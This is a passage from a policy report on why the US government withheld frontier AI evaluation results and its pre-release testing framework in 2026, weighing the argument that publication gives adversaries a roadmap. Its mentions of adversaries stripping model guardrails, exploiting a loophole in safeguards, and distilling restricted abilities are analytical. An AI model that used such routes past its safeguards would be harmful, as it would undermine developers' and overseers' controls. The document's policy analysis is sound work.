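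Either way, the official who sets the threshold heads an intelligence agency with an interest in the abilities being measured, since a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to people who break into foreign networks. The director may still set the threshold well, because the NSA knows more about offensive hacking than any other part of the government and also has a defensive mission. But outsiders cannot check the threshold, and the Congressional Research Service included the definition of a covered frontier model in its list of what the order leaves unspecified.

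The same paragraph provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It sets no deadline and does not define when sharing is appropriate or specify which researchers qualify. It also does not give developers a right to the results of tests on their own models. Because the process is classified, the agencies would have to share with cleared people or write an unclassified version. The Biden memorandum was firmer because it made one institute responsible for telling developers the results.

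Paragraph (b) required the agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model meets the definition, and then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. This access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure that receive it before the public. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

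The government accepts conditions for this access, including confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers have good reasons to want these conditions, since they are handing over an unreleased product worth billions of dollars. But a nondisclosure promise to a company could prevent an agency from publishing a result that was never classified. A legislator who got an evaluation declassified might then find that the agency had also promised the developer not to release it.

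Under paragraph (c), the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. It also pointed out a problem that supporters of secret testing seldom mention, which is that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computers gives spies a single attractive target.

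Section 3 doesn't require anyone to report results, or even a summary of them, to Congress or the public, and it has no equivalent of the yearly report to the president under Biden's 2024 memorandum. It doesn't prohibit such reports either, and other laws on intelligence oversight may require some of them. But the order itself gives no outsider a right to enforce any part of it in court. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, the order would let its officials tell the developer but wouldn't require them to tell anyone else.

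### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The Journal relied on multiple people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

According to Gizmodo, one of the officials behind the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He leads a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, and section 3 required the agencies to consult him, among others. It isn't clear who else took part, or whether the instruction went through the Commerce secretary.

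The Journal's sources said CAISI was to hold its reports while the administration put the new order into effect, a reason that sounds temporary. The instruction also came amid growing worry that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A pause to sort out responsibilities should end once the new system is in place. A fear that the reports helped attackers could justify a lasting halt, or a rule that released general findings but withheld technical details.

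Officials were also competing over who should do the testing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. An agency that publishes its evaluations is more visible than one that doesn't, so stopping CAISI from publishing would have helped its rivals whatever the security benefits. This may have been a motive, but nobody has shown that it was.

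The administration neither confirmed nor denied the direction. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions. The public had a named official and a news report based on unnamed sources, but no document. Nobody had explained which past report had helped an adversary, or how.

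The sources did not say that anyone had classified CAISI's work. They expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and sharing its work with other agencies. Telling a small office to stop publishing is easier than classifying its reports. Under Obama's order, an official who classifies a report has to cite a category, be able to describe the damage disclosure could cause, and set an end date. The order also bans classifying information to hide errors or embarrassment. These rules cover only decisions about classification, so they don't apply to an official who tells an office to stop publishing.

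Later events suggest that the halt was more than a short transition. The 60 days ended on August 1, and the White House said it had met the deadline. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. ABC News also ran the story, as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But the center's assessments of Chinese models had continued to appear, so the halt seems to have applied mainly to American models, which Congress could most easily act on.

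The center had other problems that might have slowed its publishing even without an instruction. A director hired in April was fired within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in, and other staff had left. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

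Critics of this arrangement feared that political officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right. Publication would have let outsiders look for signs of interference, for example by comparing the center's conclusions with UK AISI's on the same model. Without publication, outsiders have to rely on former employees talking to reporters.

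### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that section 3(b) called for was due on August 1. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished but declined to describe it. The official reportedly said that things might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and model thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies with the most at stake had some idea of the rules, while their smaller competitors, outside evaluators and the public did not. The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

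A document about procedure would normally be among the easiest to publish because it need not include test results. It might explain how a company submits a model, what the government promises in return and how the two sides choose trusted partners. Parts of the framework could still be sensitive, such as details of where the government stores unreleased models or how it guards them, but such parts are usually redacted.

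The text matters more because the government's dealings with AI companies in the summer of 2026 were not always voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after allowing a limited set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners. The directive did not rest on Executive Order 14409, and a company could in principle refuse to use the framework, but a developer that had watched the June suspension might not feel free to do so.

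### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on limits to executive power, filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. FOIA lets anyone request federal agency records, and an agency that refuses has to rely on one of nine exemptions.

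In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part or under consideration. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had announced in July under another section of the order. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, or for any model's test results, so even if the government granted the requests in full, the public would learn how it reviews models but not what it has found.

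The group wanted a fast answer because new models were going through the review every few weeks and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE appeared to depend on. On August 17 the cyber director's office replied that it could not answer within the usual 20 working days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not respond in time to the request for a fast answer, and the science office asked the group to send its request another way.

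Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the administration created a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it has not seen. This is a litigant's description, and the government would reply that participation is voluntary. Protect Democracy (2026) also filed a motion that day asking the judge to order faster processing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists supporting statements, including one from Josh Becker, a California state senator. State legislators have no more access to the framework than other citizens.

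The science office made its first release quickly, handing over 132 pages by September 15 with almost everything redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reviewed the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and learned little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the conversation.

On the same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four groups of records: the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority. On November 2, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.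 The cyber director's office had refused in a letter dated October 30.

*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), from a small site that tracks AI disputes, gives the fullest account of the letter. The office, writing for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and was withholding every page. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals. A list attached to the letter, known as a Vaughn index, describes each record and the exemptions claimed for it.

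| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Despite the refusal, the list shows that the framework is only seven pages long. The messages about trusted partners began more than a month before the date on the framework, so the government was deciding who could have early access to models before it had finished writing the rules. The government pointed only to the draft executive order for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order. The list has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms, perhaps because nobody had written any down or because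 the search missed them.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and the government's use of it for the framework seems to conflict with what the White House official said in August. The official may have been speaking loosely about a document that had a few classified passages, or someone may have classified it afterward. Obama's order allows officials to classify a record after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document, and with the personal participation or direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classified information. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't show which explanation is right.

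The government wrote in the letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches none of the three classification levels in Obama's order, which uses "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The mismatch may be careless drafting, but it leaves readers unable to tell how sensitive the government thinks the framework is.

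Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects what companies share with the government about cyber threats. That law might cover something a company submitted, but it seems an odd basis for withholding a framework the government wrote itself.

Exemption 5 covers privileged communications, including legal advice, presidential communications and internal deliberation. It looks strong for the draft order, which includes discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers, but more doubtful for the framework. Since *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* in 1975, courts have held that the protection for deliberation covers advice given before a decision, but not the rules an agency then applies. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge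 of the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, partly because officials had circulated it widely. Protect Democracy could argue that the framework deserves no more protection, because three companies had read a draft of it.

The government has a better security case for withholding the list of trusted partners. A foreign agency trying to steal an unreleased model would find the list useful, because a rural hospital or a local utility may be easier to break into than Anthropic. Besides national security, the government cited Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, saying it had drawn the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. The agencies could probably publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them.

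A judge could order the agencies to justify each exemption in more detail, or read the seven pages in private and decide whether any part can be released. The government says it can't reasonably separate even one releasable passage from the rest. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims.

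## The "roadmap to adversaries" objection, premise by premise

The Trump administration has not publicly explained how an adversary would use a finding about an American model. One explanation is the roadmap objection, the claim that publishing capability findings shows adversaries what to build, steal or attack.

### Who has made the objection

No intelligence agency appears to have said on the record that disclosing AI evaluations would give adversaries a roadmap. The officials involved in withholding the evaluations have said less than that, at least in public.

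Gizmodo reported that the halt in CAISI's publications came amid concern that people could misuse Mythos and similar models. That concern is about the models, and someone can share it and still think a report on what they can do is harmless, or even that the danger is a reason to publish. The White House's refusal in August to describe its framework is not an argument against disclosure either.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, came closer in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He wrote that the country can't ignore the risk of adversaries taking American technology, or of foreign governments disrupting it with malicious prompts and corrupted data. He put the theft risk more plainly than any other official, but he also asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

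The tech trade group NetChoice has objected to disclosure duties for a different reason. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told Roll Call (2026) that the auditing and data-sharing rules in a bill to establish CAISI by statute could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk. The quoted complaint is about business confidentiality, although a foreign rival would also want those secrets.

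This section therefore has to piece the argument together from officials' statements about theft and misuse, and from older legal reasoning about government secrets. The argument deserves a careful reconstruction because the underlying worry is reasonable.

### The argument in its strongest form

Suppose, in an invented case, that the NSA finds that an unreleased American model can take control of the pumps in several kinds of water plant. The objection to publishing the finding runs as follows:

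1. Foreign agencies do not already know it.
2. The news would help them. They could train their own models in the same skill, try to steal this one, or start probing water plants. They might also learn which attacks American defenders can detect.
3. That harm would outweigh whatever the utilities and the public gained from hearing.
4. No summary, redaction or delay would remove the harm, because even a vague announcement would start adversaries looking.

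All four premises have to be true of the same piece of information. An official who shows that the attack code is dangerous has not shown that the score is dangerous. But the official doesn't need to be certain, because a small chance of a poisoned water supply could justify withholding information if publishing it would achieve very little.

### What adversaries already know

An adversary can test any model that is on sale if it can get accounts, and Chinese companies have had many. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A company with that much of a model's output probably has a fair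 idea of what the model can do, and a Chinese intelligence service could ask the company or open its own accounts.

The halt in CAISI's reports shows how quickly a finding can stop being new. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, with additional guardrails, in the same week that the Wall Street Journal first reported the halt. After that, anyone could experiment with the model to learn about its abilities.

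Safeguards weaken this reply somewhat, because government testers often use a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, while a foreign tester gets refusals and may underestimate the model. But safeguards have gaps. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, apparently because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' limits on finding software flaws. A finding about such a loophole is more like a software flaw than a score, and publishing it is dangerous because people could use it to reach an ability the developer has blocked.

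Adversaries can also learn from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these trail the leading closed models by some months. A foreign agency can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, retrain it and test it as thoroughly as the NSA tests an American one. The agency can then infer that the leading American models are at least as capable.

The height of that floor depends on the difficulty of the task. Anthropic compared its models with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on synthetic social media data, in which invented people of interest hid their tracks with varying skill. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium samples but fell behind on the hard ones, where the data was noisier and the people hid better. It matched Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on a second task, which involved classification. Anthropic called the results suggestive because the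 data wasn't fully realistic. If the pattern holds for hacking, an adversary can learn least from its own tests about the hardest tasks, which tend to produce the critical findings.

Anthropic's publication of that comparison also shows that developers voluntarily release scores on security-relevant abilities. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic had also advertised Mythos's skill at finding software flaws while limiting the model to selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. A foreign agency could not try the model but had read the headline finding.

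Even without such announcements, adversaries could have extrapolated from past progress. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body founded by the leading developers, describes the cyber abilities of current models as following "a longstanding trendline" rather than as an unexpected jump. The Five Eyes agencies had publicly said in June where the trend led.

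But a general trend does not reliably predict specific surprises. An agency that expected models to keep improving at hacking would still not have known in November 2026 that two companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. In the water-plant case, it would not know that this particular model is good at hacking pumps.

The premise that adversaries don't know is therefore mostly false for the general abilities of a public model. It can be true for a loophole in a public model's safeguards, for an ability that appears only with the safeguards off, and for nearly anything specific about an unreleased model, but only for a time. If the developer plans to sell the model, outsiders will soon be able to test it, whereas details of a model kept inside the company for a year could stay secret for most of that year.

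### What adversaries could do with a finding

The best evidence that adversaries want what American AI companies have is the record of spying and copying. Four former officials testified about it to the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said an officer of China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said work against such spying "has lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said the targets had widened to include private companies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said many states were poorly equipped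 to track Chinese spying.

Yusuf Mahmood had made a similar case in April to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His *Written Testimony* described Chinese companies and state-backed operatives as using "increasingly aggressive methods to steal and subvert American AI".

This evidence shows that the thieves have motive and opportunity, but not that published evaluations guide them. In Defense One's account of the July hearing, none of the witnesses blamed a test report for attracting a spy. They asked for more counterintelligence, and the White House had not set up a dedicated framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum research. Chinese intelligence doesn't need CAISI's evaluations to identify OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as targets.

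A finding might still help a thief choose what to steal from those companies. RAND, the research organization, has studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the ideas about training and design that make a model better. It identified 44 ways to attack them and matched five levels of security to five levels of adversary, in what it called a "systematic roadmap" for protecting them. A spy who can steal only one thing would want to know which team's method produced the model that can defeat a water plant's defenses. He could learn that from a technical report that credited the jump in capability to a particular kind of training, but not from the threshold result alone.

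The other route is distillation, which copies a model's abilities without breaking in. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation is also a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, which reports on the September advisory. The agencies objected to companies using it to extract restricted abilities on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the campaigns spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms, and the agencies took that scale as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

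Kratsios had explained the White House's concern in April, in comments reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and can strip away the original models' guardrails.

A published score could make distillation more efficient, but the saving would be trivial. Suppose a company can afford ten million queries and wants a model that is good at finding software flaws. If an evaluation shows that one American model is far better at this than three others, the company can send all its queries to that model. Without the score, it could still find the best model with a few thousand test queries, and public benchmarks would narrow the choice before that.

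This evidence supports the objection only in part. A company can distill only a model it can query, and it can test any model it can query, so when distillation is the danger, the company seldom learns anything new from a disclosed finding. A finding about an unreleased model would be new to an adversary, but the adversary would have to steal the weights or the methods, which is much harder. Only the spying evidence supports the objection in that case, and it does so best when the finding reveals something a spy could not guess, such as the existence of a secret model with an unusual skill.

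Findings that identify targets, such as a list of the kinds of water plant the model defeated, are more dangerous. An attacker wouldn't need a comparable model, since human hackers could start with the same list.

The last part of the premise concerns detection. An evaluation might test the defenders as well as the model. For example, a government team could let a model attack a simulated network and find that the monitoring software detected seven of ten attacks. Details of the three it missed would be very useful to an adversary. The 70 percent detection rate alone would be less useful, although it would show that the monitoring is worth trying to beat.

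The agencies have been willing to reveal what they can detect. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies' September advisory lists which American models each Chinese company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. The six companies now know which disguises failed, and some will have changed them. The agencies evidently decided that helping American developers mattered more. The advisory perhaps did little harm, since the agencies may have held back their best methods and OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly accused several of the companies. Still, the NSA published something close to a guide to its detection work because defenders could use it. It's hard to see why a one-line test result would in principle be too dangerous to publish.

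CAISI has also published reports on security vulnerabilities it found in DeepSeek's models, which Senator Budd praised for helping businesses avoid them. These reports reveal some of the government's test methods, just as reports on American models would. If the fear is that adversaries will learn those methods, both kinds of report should have stopped. Stopping only the reports on American models makes sense if the fear is theft, since China has no need to steal DeepSeek's models from the United States.

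### What secrecy buys

Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on what defenders do while the adversary is ignorant. Publication has the clear disadvantage that it can't be undone, whereas an agency that keeps quiet in March can still publish in June. This is a good reason to pause when officials are unsure. It is a weaker reason for a long silence, because harm done in the meantime, such as criminals shutting down a hospital, can't be undone either.

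The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluation finds that a new model can exploit a class of flaws in common software. An adversary would discover this without help in four months. Defenders need three months to fix the flaws once they know about them. The initial assumptions are that the adversary attacks as soon as it learns this, that a private warning reaches every defender without leaking, and that unwarned defenders start work when the attacks begin.

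If the government tells nobody, the attacks begin in month four and the defenders finish in month seven, so they are exposed for three months. If it publishes at once, the attacks begin immediately and the defenders finish in month three, so they are again exposed for three months. If it warns the defenders privately, they finish in month three, a month before the adversary is ready, and are never exposed.

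Changing the two numbers gives these results, all in months:

| Adversary learns anyway after | Defenders need | Exposure under total silence | Exposure after a private warning | Exposure after immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 36 |

Total silence postpones the exposure but never shortens it. That helps if defenders happen to replace the old software in the meantime, but they have no particular reason to hurry. Only the private warning shortens the exposure, by either the adversary's delay or the defenders' repair time, whichever is shorter.

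The third row may be the realistic one for a model nearing release. The government has at most 30 days with a covered model, and the Brennan Center points out that testers and developers might disagree about how serious the flaws are and that even agreed fixes take time to roll out. The last row, where the fix takes three years, is closer to replacing an encryption method across the internet, and four months of secrecy would cover only a small part of that time.

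Two of the assumptions favor secrecy. In practice, a private warning misses many defenders, and an adversary that reads an announcement still has to build the attack. Suppose the warning reaches 40 percent of defenders and the adversary needs two months to turn the news into a working attack. If the finding is published immediately, everyone starts repairs at once and finishes after three months. Attacks begin after two, so defenders are exposed for one month. If there is only a private warning, 40 percent of defenders are safe and the other 60 percent are exposed for the full three months. The average exposure is then 1.8 months, so publication is now better. With these numbers, the private warning is better only if it reaches more than two-thirds of defenders.

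The answer depends on how many defenders officials can reach privately, and in spring 2026 lawmakers doubted that the existing channels were good enough. The *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* (Office of Representative Latta, 2026) told Cairncross on May 13 that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws "at a scale that existing public and private processes are not equipped to handle". It asked his office to plan for a surge of reports and to give more trusted defenders controlled access to the models. Less than four weeks later, Cairncross had reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports, but GOLD EAGLE, the flaw clearinghouse that could have made withholding them useful, was not yet in place.

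The illustration leaves out findings that nobody can patch. If a model makes a toxin easier to produce, there may be no equivalent of a software update, and every month that fewer people know how to make it could be valuable. That is a reason to keep the procedure secret for a long time, but little reason to withhold the fact that the model makes production easier, which doctors, chemical suppliers and legislators would need to know to prepare at all.

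Officials also decide which of their own secrets to keep, and they tend to keep too many. *AI and Declassification* (Klein 2024) quotes Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, as saying that overclassification "undermines the basic trust that the public has in its government". People blame an agency if an attacker uses something it published, but they rarely blame it for an attack that a warning might have prevented, because few of them learn that there was a warning to give. The premise that harm outweighs benefit may be true of a particular finding, but an agency's assertion is weak evidence for it.

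### Summaries, redactions and delays

The objection rules out every kind of disclosure only if no edited version is safe. The best support for this further premise comes from freedom-of-information law. An agency that refuses a request must normally admit that the records exist and give specific reasons for withholding them. But the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, has recognized that sometimes even acknowledging the "existence or nonexistence" of records could do harm. An agency may then refuse to confirm or deny that they exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Similarly, if a developer has not publicly disclosed that it has trained a certain model, confirming that the NSA tested it would reveal that the model exists.

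This is an exception. The government did not use it for its own testing framework, and disclosed the framework's existence, date and length to Protect Democracy.

The mosaic argument is a subtler version that extends the reasoning behind the compilation rule in Obama's order. Because harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined, an agency must sometimes withhold pieces that look innocent. Suppose an agency announces that a model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks. It later mentions that it has added two networks that run one manufacturer's pump controllers, and then reports that the same model has completed 8 of 12. If the earlier results haven't changed, the model must have broken into both new networks. Anyone can therefore work out by subtraction that this manufacturer's controllers are vulnerable, even though nobody published that fact.

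AI reduces the labor this sort of reasoning takes. Klein warned in 2024 that adversaries could use language models to exploit American transparency. A foreign agency that once needed many analysts to read every budget document, job advertisement and technical report could have a model look for the combinations.

The mosaic argument has no natural limit. Any fact might be the missing piece of something, so an official can use the argument against any release without saying what the finished picture would show. In the example, an official could say that the secret is the pump controllers, and that a reader could infer it by combining the exact scores with the description of the new networks. The agency could prevent this by reporting both results as "more than half" or by leaving out the manufacturer. It could also give a language model the draft release and everything the agency had already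 published, and test what the model could infer. Klein noted that these models can help officials redact and declassify documents, so they are useful to officials as well as adversaries. A mosaic claim deserves weight when an official can describe the inference, at least to a judge or a cleared legislator.

Delaying publication can also reduce exposure. In the timing illustration with the 40 percent warning, the agency could warn those defenders privately and publish one month later. The adversary would have its attack ready in month three, just as the warned defenders finished. The other 60 percent would start in month one, finish in month four and be exposed for one month. Average exposure would fall to 0.6 months, lower than if the agency published at once or never published. Delaying longer than a month would not reduce it further.

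The people asking for disclosure have generally accepted this kind of editing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) allows that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but insists that the government publish its standards, requirements and structure. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration in August for an unclassified answer on its policy for limiting access to models, "with a classified annex if necessary". They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security because companies and customers would keep building and using trusted American models. Both letters concern the government's rules more than its test results, but separating public text from secret material would also suit an evaluation report.

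Anthropic, an AI developer, has suggested something similar for developers' own tests. Under its proposed rule, companies would publish a summary of their test procedures and results with each new model. They could redact trade secrets and anything that would "materially compromise public safety or the security of the model", but would have to mark what they had left out, so legislators could ask about it.

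Developers can also redact too much. Lawfare examined four transparency bills that let developers redact their safety plans for reasons including national security, cybersecurity and trade secrets. It approved of allowing redactions but thought the treatment of trade secrets could make the bills backfire. A company that can redact anything may publish a document that looks open but that readers learn nothing from. This risk is a reason to have someone check the redactions, but it doesn't show that a safe summary is impossible.

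Outsiders could do some of the checking in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, many of which already do classified work, as third-party assessors of the standards behind the government's classified tests. This would not require publication, so even an official who fully accepts the roadmap objection could agree to it.

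### Which details the objection covers

The premises lead to different conclusions about the six levels of detail, from the fact that a model was tested to its specific flaws, depending on whether the public can use the model.

| Level of detail | Public model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of testing | Not covered | Covered only if the model's existence is a secret |
| The threshold result | Not covered, unless it reveals a gap in safeguards | Covered for a short time, while officials warn defenders |
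| The score | Not covered, unless it singles out targets | The same short delay, with any breakdown by target removed |
| The test tasks and the threshold | Tasks often covered, the threshold rarely | The same |
| The elicitation methods | Exact prompts and tools covered, the budget and a general description not | The same |
| The specific flaws or procedures | Covered until defenders fix the flaws; weapons procedures covered indefinitely | The same |

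The objection is strong in the bottom row and for parts of the two rows above it, but weak for the results legislators and the public would mostly want. The delays in the right-hand column should be short because they are meant to give defenders a head start. If officials are not warning any defenders, the timing illustration gives little reason to delay.

The hardest case for disclosure is an unreleased model with an unexpected ability that defenders will need years to counter. The December cryptography findings come close to this, since even the bare result may have helped an adversary and any useful advice contained a hint. But defenders can't carry out a replacement that takes years in secret, so officials had to say something.

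The objection concerns what adversaries learn from publication, so it doesn't apply in the same way to classified briefings of legislators, which publish nothing. To block a briefing, an official would need to argue that the legislators or their staff would leak the finding or that spies would get it from them. This can happen, and the risk grows with the number of people briefed. But many others already know the finding, so what matters is how much risk the briefing adds. Suppose 300 people at the developer, the agencies and the trusted partners know a finding, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 25.9 percent. Briefing eight legislators who are each as likely to leak it raises that to about 26.5 percent.

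A legislator may be a more attractive target than an engineer, or more tempted to talk to a reporter. Officials can respond by briefing fewer people, using a secure room and keeping the documents afterward. They can also leave out the attack code and exact prompts, which legislators don't need.

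## Earlier disputes over publishing what systems can do

Officials worried about giving adversaries a roadmap long before anyone tested AI models. In four earlier disputes, the US government or its advisers had to decide whether to publish a weapon's weaknesses, the condition of an allied army, information on making a dangerous virus, or a software flaw. Some of the material became public anyway, so the warnings can be compared with what the public record shows happened afterward.

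### Weapons that do badly in tests

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because American troops in Vietnam had died carrying M16 rifles that jammed. The office judges whether weapons are ready for combat and reports its findings to the defense secretary and Congress each year. Its reports have covered an inaccurate gun on the F-35 and safety concerns about the president's new helicopter.

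An enemy would want to know where American weapons are weak. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office took its reports offline after the September 11 attacks and restored them around 2010, according to *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. In December 2021 the office's acting head, Raymond O'Toole, announced that it would write two editions of its next report. He wanted to give Congress details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported. The fuller edition was labeled "controlled unclassified information", a category for unclassified material that agencies still restrict, and was available only to lawmakers and Defense Department staff. The public edition left out performance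 data on more than 20 programs, including the Navy's Ford-class aircraft carrier, Breaking Defense (2022) found.

POGO then obtained the restricted edition and released it. According to Inside Defense, that edition showed that on average only 61 percent of the F-35 fleet was available, below the Pentagon's goal. A foreign war planner could make some use of that number. But Breaking Defense read the F-35 section closely and found little that would surprise anyone who followed the program. Other sections may have been more sensitive.

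Congress responded in 2022 by amending the U.S. Code. A director who sends Congress a classified or controlled report must now at the same time send a version that needs no safeguarding. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the office dropped the two-edition system in January 2023 and restored the detail.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. In a statement quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon made a version of the mosaic argument, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified data points into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

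The removal protected very little. POGO found on August 17 that the files were still online at their old addresses, and posted its own archive of them. Foreign agencies had also had years to download the old reports. Restricting future reports might protect more, but the defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft didn't clarify whether the office would do that.

POGO also thinks the removal broke the law, because a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send to Congress. In an August 12 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross accepted that some findings have to be classified, but asked what analysis had led the Pentagon to take down reports that were all unclassified (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of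 Congress were still demanding answers at the end of the month.

Their letter also addressed cuts at the office, which may matter more than the missing links because a result that testers never produce can't be published, leaked or reported to Congress. A reorganization in May 2025 had cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programs it oversees had fallen from 265 to 173. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings.

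### The strength of the Afghan army

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) audited US spending in the country. Its quarterly reports included the size of the Afghan forces, which the United States largely paid for, and the share of the country's 407 districts that the Afghan government controlled.

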